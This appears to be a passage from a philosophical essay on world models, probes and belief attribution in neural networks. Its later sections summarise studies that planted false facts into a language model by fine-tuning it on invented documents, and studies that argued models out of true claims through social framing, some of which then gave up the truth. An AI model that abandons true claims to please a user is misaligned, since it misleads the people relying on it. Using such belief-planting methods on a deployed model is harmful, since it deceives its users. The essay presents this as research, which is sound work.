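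Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, changed the actual test conditions, including the shape of the orbits and the mass of the star. Training a network to track how its representation of each body changes over time helped it predict the direction of the force under the new conditions. But better estimates of a physical quantity did not necessarily produce better long-range predictions. This fits the taxi results, in which a network could have a good map and still lose track of its location.

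### Chess without familiar openings

Chess960 keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings are of little use. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used it to study a transformer with 18 layers and 270 million weights. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves, but in Chess960 its play drops closer to an amateur's.

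Expert players helped build a set of 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six ideas, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a secure forward square for a knight). The researchers trained probes, mostly on positions from ordinary chess, to detect these ideas in the network's activations. In the early layers, the best probes reached accuracies of up to about 85%. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

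When Lomasov and colleagues applied probes trained on ordinary chess to Chess960, accuracy fell for all six ideas. The best method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. They summarise the drop as 10–20%, but their detailed results show drops of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not understand the ideas.

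That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the change of game affected the probes as well as the network. A probe that has seen outposts only in ordinary positions may have learned to detect something else that occurs with them there. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better for most ideas, but 240 positions is a small training set. The early results are also hard to interpret because layer 2 is close to the raw description of the board, so a probe there may itself partly compute the idea from the pieces.

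The fall in the later layers also occurred in ordinary chess, which the network plays very well. The network may use these ideas early and then discard them, keep them in a form that the probes cannot read, or play without them. The researchers did not change the activations, so their results do not show which explanation is right. The drop in playing strength is better evidence that the network depends on familiar surroundings, but it does not show whether the information that fails in Chess960 had a token.

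### Recovering a model of the world from choices

All these experiments looked for signs that a network lacked information. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that some agents must have it. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach goals, and its *policy* is the set of choices it would make for every goal and history of events. A *world model* is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

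The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and it may also receive a choice between several sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. An observer who knows only the policy can then estimate each probability p with an error no greater than

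√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A door with two states, open and closed, shows how this works. Pushing the closed door opens it with probability 0.7, and otherwise it stays closed. Pulling the open door always closes it, and the other two actions do nothing. The agent has learned to handle the door, and an observer wants to find the 0.7 without touching it. The door starts open, and the observer gives the agent a choice between two goals, each of which involves pushing the closed door ten times:

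- pull first, and then have the door open on at most k of the ten pushes
- push first, and then have it open on more than k of them

The agent cannot control how often the door opens, so all it can do is choose the likelier goal. Its first action reveals the choice:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Push |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Push |
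| 7 | 62% | 38% | Pull |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Pull |

The observer raises k from 0 and finds that the agent switches from pushing to pulling at 7. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is exact here by luck, since a door that opens 68% of the time would make the agent switch at the same point. Ten pushes need a goal of 21 steps, one for the first action and two for each push. For a perfect agent, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.145. With 1,000 pushes, the limit falls to about 0.014.

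An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely goal if that goal's chance is at least half that of the other. It could therefore choose either goal when k is 6 or 7, but not when k is 5 or 8. The switch might come at 6, 7 or 8, so the agent's behaviour would still narrow the estimate for the door to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the average error still fell as they became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the result requires a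 failure rate below one half.

### What an observer can recover and what an agent represents

An agent can satisfy the theorem without representing what the observer recovers. Suppose a programmer instructs the door agent to push first if k is 6 or less and to pull first otherwise. While it works, the agent has a token for k and perhaps others for the state of the door and the number of pushes so far. It doesn't need a token that means "the door opens 70% of the time". The observer can infer that fact from the value of k at which the agent switches from pushing first to pulling first, but the agent cannot.

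Another agent might store the number 0.7, calculate the chances for each value of k, and choose the option with the higher chance. The two agents would have the same policy for these goals, so the observer would recover the same estimate from both. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but does not establish how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows.

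Changing the door would not separate the two agents either. Suppose it begins to stick and opens on only 30% of pushes. When k is 6, both agents still push first and succeed about 1% of the time, although pulling first would succeed about 99% of the time. The observer would still recover 0.7 from both, but that figure would now be false. Other routines could use the number only in the agent that stores it, just as they could use the circuit tester's record that a supply had passed, and the policy does not reveal this difference.

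The theorem still doesn't let us find information in just anything. In Chandler's counterexample to Hadley, the tyre model made no difference to any function of the dead animal. The door agent's success, however, depends on how often the door opens, and a different door would have required a different policy. By Chandler's standard, the agent therefore has this information, even if it has no token for it.

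Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks's case against internal representations. It shows that a sufficiently general agent needs information about its world, but Brooks could accept that and still deny that the agent needs a central model. The number of possible goals, which Cifuentes notes grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, poses a stronger challenge to his view. No agent could store a separate instruction for every long goal, so a general agent must reuse some of its information across goals. But a shared set of weights could do that as well as a stored model could.

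### Agents with narrow goals

The theorem does not apply to an agent that is competent only at a narrow range of tasks. Richens and colleagues also proved that no procedure can recover useful limits on the probabilities from the policy of a *myopic* agent, even a perfect one. A myopic agent pursues only goals it must achieve with its next action. For example, if the door is closed and the goal is to have it open next, the agent should push whether pushing works 10% or 90% of the time, because pulling never works.

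Many narrow agents look further ahead than that. A chess program may plan many moves in advance, but only to win, and the taxi networks had only to reach a destination. Neither theorem determines how much the policies of such agents must reveal. In Manhattan, each legal move leads to a definite intersection, so p is always 0 or 1 and the error in the formula is zero. An agent that met the theorem's assumptions there would reveal an exact street map. A few detours were enough to make the shortest-path network fail, so it did not meet those assumptions, and its lack of a good map is consistent with the theorem.

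The random-walk network shows the opposite limitation. The map produced from its policy was full of impossible streets, even though its activations contained a nearly perfect map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent has learned if the agent makes planning errors, and that probing may succeed then. Failing to recover a world model from a narrow or unreliable agent's choices is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't have one.

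## Whether unrepresented information can ground the attribution of belief

An observer can work out from the door agent's choices that the door opens on 70% of pushes, even if no token in the agent means this. Cummins would deny that the agent believes the door usually opens, although it would be natural to describe it that way. In his view, inexplicit information helps to explain what a system does, but it "doesn't function anything like knowledge or belief, even tacit knowledge or belief".

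### What Cummins requires of a belief

Cummins sets three conditions for attributing a belief: the system must contain a representation of the world, it must be able to use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and the representation must be open to assessment by evidence. CHESS's record of the position comes close to meeting all three. If the record shows a black knight on f6, CHESS can infer that its own pawn on e4 is in danger, and when the knight moves away, CHESS corrects the record. In the version of CHESS that constructs the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, the goal is also a token with a content, but it isn't a belief, because it doesn't describe the world and evidence can't show it to be false. The queen rule that CHESS executes has no token, so it fails the first condition.

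Cummins calls these conditions necessary but doesn't claim that they are sufficient. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that the earth is flat can use the supposition as a premise and test it against evidence without believing it. A full theory of belief would have to add something about commitment. Cummins can exclude inexplicit information without such a theory, but he needs a reason to hold that belief requires a token, which several philosophers deny.

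### Attributions that predict and fit a design

Dennett holds that an attribution of belief is right if it predicts what a system does and fits the system's design. To predict a chess computer's move, one assumes that it wants to win and knows the position, works out what a good player would do, and expects that move. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, Dennett thinks people can't do without this method because an engineer who tracked every circuit could in principle predict the machine more accurately, but would be far too slow to use the predictions during a game. On design, Chandler quotes Dennett as saying that something "wired up rationally" doesn't need to do any further thinking. An interpreter should look for the content that makes sense of the wiring.

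Prediction alone is a weak requirement. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that some versions of this view might imply that thermometers have beliefs. Once the appeal to design is added, Dennett's test gives different answers for different versions of CHESS. One version brings its queen out only because strong opponents attack its knights. For that version, the attribution gives wrong predictions against beginners, and no part of the design is meant to bring the queen out. For the version with the explicit instruction, the attribution predicts the moves and fits the programmer's purpose, so Dennett can accept it, although Cummins can't.

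A belief normally shows up in more than one kind of behaviour. A player who believed in moving the queen out early would recommend it to a beginner, and might reconsider after losing twenty games that way. CHESS would do neither, so even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to hesitate to attribute the belief to it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested language models on a wider range of behaviour. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others calling for a decision. They looked for a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, that would predict all 16 answers.

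Suppose a model's degree of belief that a certain player is the werewolf is 0.15. It should accept a bet that wins nine points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise, because the average gain is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points. If the bet won only four points, the model should refuse it, because it would lose 0.25 points on average. If the model is instructed to act on any probability above 10%, it should act, but not if the threshold is 20%.

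For the most capable models, numbers assigned to each case based on some of the answers predicted the other answers well. They ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second number per case didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable, and they often chose differently when Smolin and Wilder described a decision differently, even when the odds were the same.

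This is better support for an attribution of belief than the designer had for the remark about the queen, because one number has to predict many kinds of decision. But it doesn't show that the models contain a token for the number, because an observer would recover the same 70% from both door agents, though only one stored it. Smolin and Wilder leave the question of inner states open.

Behaviour can also fit more than one combination of beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals. We can usually guess an animal's basic drives and then infer its beliefs from what it does, but we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, some of the weaker models needed a higher probability to act when the decision took the form of a bet. These models may have had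 incoherent beliefs, or they may have been risk-averse.

### Beliefs defined by function

Chandler agrees with Dennett that belief doesn't need a token, but bases belief on function. Suppose an organism's trait has the function of producing a certain result, and can do so only in certain circumstances. If the organism has no mechanism for detecting those circumstances, Chandler says it tacitly believes they obtain. If it has such a mechanism, the belief is explicit. Chandler also says the organism desires the result.

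One of Chandler's examples is a fungus that preys on roundworms. When a worm rubs against it, the fungus forms a small loop that strangles the worm. No state of the fungus seems to represent a dead worm, but the loop's purpose is to kill worms, so Chandler says the fungus wants to kill the worm. By his definition of belief, the fungus should also tacitly believe that whatever is rubbing against it is edible, if it has no way of checking.

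This is why Chandler reads the designer's remark about the queen as describing a desire, a reading that best suits the version of CHESS with the instruction. The designer's word "should" also implies a judgement that early queen moves are good. Chandler's definitions can account for this judgement too. If the instruction is there to help CHESS win, it can do that only if early queen moves are good, so CHESS tacitly believes that they are.

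The theory gives beliefs a definite content without requiring tokens, but it makes beliefs very easy to have. A giraffe's legs have the function of carrying it, and they can do so only if gravity is not much stronger than it actually is. The giraffe cannot check this, so by Chandler's definition it has a tacit belief about the strength of gravity.

Dretske allowed tacit beliefs in a narrower range of cases. He described a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes, because doing so brings food. The rat has inner states that indicate its hunger and the light, but none that means "pressing the lever brings food". Dretske said the rat tacitly believes this, because what it has learned connects states that already have content. His restriction excludes the giraffe's legs, much as a similar one separated CHESS from the rubber band. Chandler doubts that Dennett would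 accept anything so strict.

Chandler denies that any belief is an inner state, even where there is a token. If an animal sinks whenever its pouch is full of lead, the lead explains the tendency to sink but is not that tendency. Similarly, a token may explain why an organism has a belief without being the belief.

### Patterns of action and response

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions, which *AI Wellbeing* says include dispositions to act, to think and to have conscious experiences. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge will look there for milk, infer that nobody needs to buy any, and feel surprised if there is none. A person may fit only part of such a pattern. In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson discusses people who sincerely reject a racist opinion but behave as though they held it. Schwitzgebel would say that such a person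 is in between believing and not believing, and that there need not be a hidden fact that settles whether they believe it.

His account suits language models that can use a fact in some ways and not in others. It leaves open whether they could fit the whole pattern, because nobody knows whether they have conscious experiences. *AI Wellbeing* notes that most theories of belief don't require consciousness. Under a dispositional theory without that requirement, many artificial systems could count as having beliefs, with few conditions on their internal workings.

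Fodor rejects all these accounts because they do without inner tokens. He is willing to speak of dispositional beliefs, such as conclusions a person would draw if asked, but he thinks they explain nothing until a token forms. Chandler traces this demand for tokens to a challenge from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A person may have several reasons for an action and act on only one, and it is hard to say what makes that one the real reason unless it caused the action. Fodor and Cummins therefore agree that CHESS doesn't believe its queen rule. They disagree about whether information without a token can explain anything, and the circuit tester example supports Cummins on this point. The tester's diagnoses are more reliable because it tests the supplies first, and the order of its steps is as much a cause as any token.

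### States that feed belief

Having a token isn't enough for belief either. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used "subdoxastic" for states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, from experiments by the vision researcher Béla Julesz, a person looks at two identical patterns of random dots, one with each eye, and sees a flat surface. If the experimenter shifts a block of dots sideways in one pattern, the block appears to float in front of or behind the rest. The viewer believes that the block looks nearer or further away, but can't say why. Some part of the visual system must have registered the difference between the two patterns, but the viewer has no belief about it.

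Stich thinks two properties distinguish beliefs from such states. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it, and a belief can combine with almost any other beliefs to produce new ones. He imagines people who come to believe that if a certain rule of grammar is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Those who also believe the rule are likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but those who merely have it stored in whatever part of the brain processes language will not. The stored rule can produce few beliefs beyond those about what somebody said or which sentences are grammatical.

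The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that even the earliest stages of perception are beliefs. Perception seems to involve inference all the way from the retina, and a state that someone uses in inference as they would use a belief has some claim to be one. Stich replies that states other than beliefs can also take part in inference. Stich's usage is better, because calling these states beliefs would not remove the difference between them and the states that combine freely. Psychologists would just need a new word for the second group.

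Stich's second property also makes Cummins's condition about premises more precise. A system may meet the condition to some degree, because information can be available for few inferences or many. GPT-3 could get from Daphne Barrington's name to her film but not from the film to her name, so that fact was available for almost as few inferences as the stored grammar. Llama could sometimes combine a newly trained fact with an older one, so its facts were available for somewhat more inferences.

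### Attributions to a whole and to a part

If a visual system has information that the viewer doesn't believe, it matters whether we attribute that information to the viewer or to the visual system. Drayson distinguishes attributing content to a person as a whole from attributing it to some part of the person. A pianist may know how to play "Moon River" without being able to describe how she does it. We can say that she herself knows that a certain way of playing is right, although she can't put it into words. Or we can say that the part of her brain that controls movement carries information about the speed and size of her movements, in which case nobody would expect her to reason about that information. Philosophers usually expect a person's beliefs to be fairly consistent and to use only concepts that the person has, but they don't expect this of a subsystem's content.

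What we attribute to a person may not match what we attribute to their parts. Schwitzgebel thinks we can describe someone's beliefs as disunified without supposing that the brain has corresponding compartments. Other philosophers, including Patricia Churchland, would revise what we say about people to fit what science discovers about their parts.

It isn't obvious what the whole is for a language model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Two conversations that use the same weights can therefore support different attributions. This is expected if belief requires tokens, since a network's tokens are in its activations and each conversation has its own activations. But a number inferred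 from one conversation also helped predict decisions in another about the same case, presumably because both drew on the same weights.

### Whether training assesses evidence

Even if a system can use a trained-in fact as a premise, Cummins also requires the fact to be open to assessment by evidence. Neural networks might seem certain to meet this condition, since training corrects their errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple training method called the delta rule:

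change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activation

This rule determines how much to correct each weight in the small network that should come on only when both its inputs are on. With a learning rate of 0.2, each weight changes by 0.2 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.2. Larger networks use an extension of this rule that also estimates how much each unit in the middle layers contributed to the error.

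The weights change in response to evidence, but this doesn't show that the network assesses the evidence. No unit in the small network receives the desired output or calculates the error. A separate training program does both and then changes the weights, much as the interpreter reads instructions that CHESS has no access to.

If CHESS loses many games because a rule brings its queen out before move 10, it could improve in several ways. Its programmer might read the records and delete the rule. A separate routine might lower the 10 by one after each such loss, so that the rule never applies after nine losses. Or CHESS might store the claim that early queen moves win games, compare it with its own results and stop relying on it. CHESS itself assesses the claim only in the last case. Training a network is most like using the separate routine, because the losses change what CHESS does without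 CHESS ever representing the advice to move the queen early.

People don't supervise the changes in their brains either, but their other beliefs can still affect what they come to believe. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain comes to believe that it is raining without deliberately weighing anything. If they know that a film crew is spraying water outside, though, they may doubt that it is raining. The delta rule allows for this only in a limited way. What a network has already learned affects its output, and so the size of the correction, but the correction always moves the output towards the target, whether or not the target is true. Language models may be less limited. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites one earlier study suggesting that models trained on conflicting claims favour the more frequent one, and another suggesting that they favour sources that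 look trustworthy, which would be closer to weighing evidence.

### Implanted facts and arguments against them

Slocum and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights, believe 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They either stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, edited the weights directly, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents in which the fact was true. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing worked badly. The prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the false facts, except for some of the most implausible ones.

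These trained-in facts had a much wider range of uses than the one about Daphne Barrington. This may be partly because the invented documents were varied and described a world in which the fact was true, including some of its consequences. Training may therefore have covered some of the inferences.

When a second model argued against the false fact, the prompted model often gave it up, while the fine-tuned model usually kept it and often argued back. Slocum and colleagues count this robustness as a sign of belief. On Cummins's conditions, it could also be a sign that the model lacks something belief requires, because a system that assessed the arguments well should often have given up the false fact. The prompted model's response was more reasonable, but its activations suggested that it had treated the fact as false from the start. It could use the fact as a premise only as someone uses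 a supposition.

A model fine-tuned on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. People can be inconsistent in a similar way. Drayson recounts an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations. One could likewise say that the model believed the false law when solving problems, but this qualified attribution is less useful for predicting its behaviour in a new kind of task.

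Models sometimes give up true claims for bad reasons. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of well-established claims without offering specific evidence against them. In one type of conversation, they got the model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friendship requires trust. Some older models then accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. Several newer models resisted longer, but the researchers still found conversations in which models reversed or suspended such claims.

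Neither stubbornness nor compliance is good evidence about belief unless the experimenter also varies the quality of the reasons. A better test would present a strong argument and a weak one with equal insistence and check whether only the strong one changed the model's answer. It should also examine the model's actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that if a model only converses, it takes no actions beyond its statements that could show which of two contradictory ones it believes. A model that uses tools does take such actions. If it agrees that Barcelona is Spain's capital but then books a hotel in Madrid for someone visiting the Spanish parliament, the conversation has probably changed only what it says.

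### The argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used neural networks to raise doubts about human beliefs. *Eliminativism* is the view that there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. Their argument goes as follows:

1. If people have beliefs, each belief is a separate state with its own content, and can help to cause one piece of thinking while playing no part in another.
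2. A network in which each weight helps to store many facts has no such states.
3. Human memory is a network of this kind.
4. Therefore, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory is like this, there are no beliefs, but they did not claim that it is. To support the first premise, they imagined that Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on the fact about the hotel, the fact about the train, or both, and we ordinarily assume that one of these answers is right.

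To support the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four middle units and one output unit to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. They trained another on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular part of the second one held the extra statement. Since each judgement used many of the same weights, they thought it made no sense to ask whether a particular stored fact had contributed to a given judgement.

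The accounts of belief avoid the conclusion in different ways. Dennett, Chandler and Schwitzgebel deny the first premise, since none of them requires a belief to be a separate inner state. They still have to explain what it means for Clouseau to rely on one fact and not the other, perhaps by appealing to what he would have concluded if the hotel had been open. Fodor accepts the first premise but denies the third, because he thinks the mind manipulates sentence-like tokens. Ramsey and colleagues expected this response, and remarked that anyone who finds eliminativism absurd could use their argument as a reason to reject such networks as theories of the mind. Patricia and Paul Churchland, by contrast, think that a theory based on the brain's patterns of activity may replace ordinary talk of beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* observes that such arguments assume this ordinary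 talk is a theory.

Cummins is in a more difficult position because he accepts something close to the first premise. He could say that beliefs are the tokens a network constructs when it uses its stored information. Ramsey and colleagues considered this reply and objected that such tokens don't last. Many people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has no pattern of activation for a fact it isn't using. If human memory works like this, by Cummins's conditions a sleeping zoologist has the information that kangaroos are marsupials but doesn't believe it. Cummins could accept this and say that talk of long-standing beliefs is about what people are ready to believe when the subject comes up. That departs from ordinary usage, though far less than saying there are no beliefs.

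More recent work casts some doubt on the second premise. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if a network turned out to store each fact separately in some hidden way. Edits that change one fact in a language model and leave others mostly unchanged are weak evidence of such separate storage, since the old fact usually survives the edit. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding treats a common cause of a group of answers as tacit knowledge, but acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether it counts as knowledge.

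The evidence for separate tokens during use is stronger. Ramsey and colleagues pointed out that a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time, but a transformer keeps a set of activations for each word, or for each square of a chessboard, so it can hold several tokens at once. As one might ask about Clouseau and the hotel, the look-ahead experiments on Leela's network tested whether a particular piece of information had played a part in a particular decision, and found that it had.

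### Five cases compared

The table applies four of the accounts to cases from the earlier programs and experiments. Fodor would largely agree with Cummins about which cases involve beliefs.

| Case and supposed belief | Cummins | Dennett | Chandler | Schwitzgebel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tester: the power supply is good | No, because there is no token | Yes, for predicting its diagnoses | Yes, and explicit, because a check detects the condition | No, because it fits too little of the pattern |
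| Directions: the house is at this corner | No, because there is no token | No, because directions do not act | Yes, tacit, if directions can have beliefs | No, because they have no responses |
| Executed queen rule: the queen should come out early | No, because CHESS cannot reason from it | Yes, for predicting its moves | A tacit desire, plus a tacit belief that such moves help | Hardly, because CHESS only acts on it |
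| One-way fact: Daphne Barrington directed the film | Not while stored, but perhaps while a token lasts | Partly, because it predicts answers in one direction | Yes, tacit, if training gave the weights the function of answering correctly | In between |
| Reportable habit: I take risks | Only if the report uses a suitable token | Yes, for predicting choices and reports | A tacit desire for risk, but no belief if training rewarded only the choices | Partly, because it acts and speaks accordingly |

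Chandler's answer about the tester is odd. Under his definition, a belief is explicit when some mechanism detects the condition, as the supply test does. The tester therefore has an explicit belief that the supply is good, although it stores nothing it could later print in a report.

Cummins is right to deny that the tester, the directions and the queen rule involve beliefs. A set of directions can carry correct information about where someone lives, but it would be strange to say that the directions believe anything. The tester and CHESS do use their information, but calling it a belief would lead people to expect inferences and revisions that these systems never make. His answer is less satisfying for the fact about Daphne Barrington, because the model can turn stored information into a token whenever it is given her name. In that case, saying which questions the model can answer is more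 informative than deciding whether it has a belief.

In the case of the reportable habit, the supposed belief is about the model itself, and the model may lack it even when the habit is strong. Suppose a model describes itself as a risk-taker and, without further training, also advises a cautious saver not to let it choose their investments. It would then be using the information as a premise, as Cummins requires. To test whether the information is open to evidence, one could show the model a record of its own cautious choices and see whether it revises the description.
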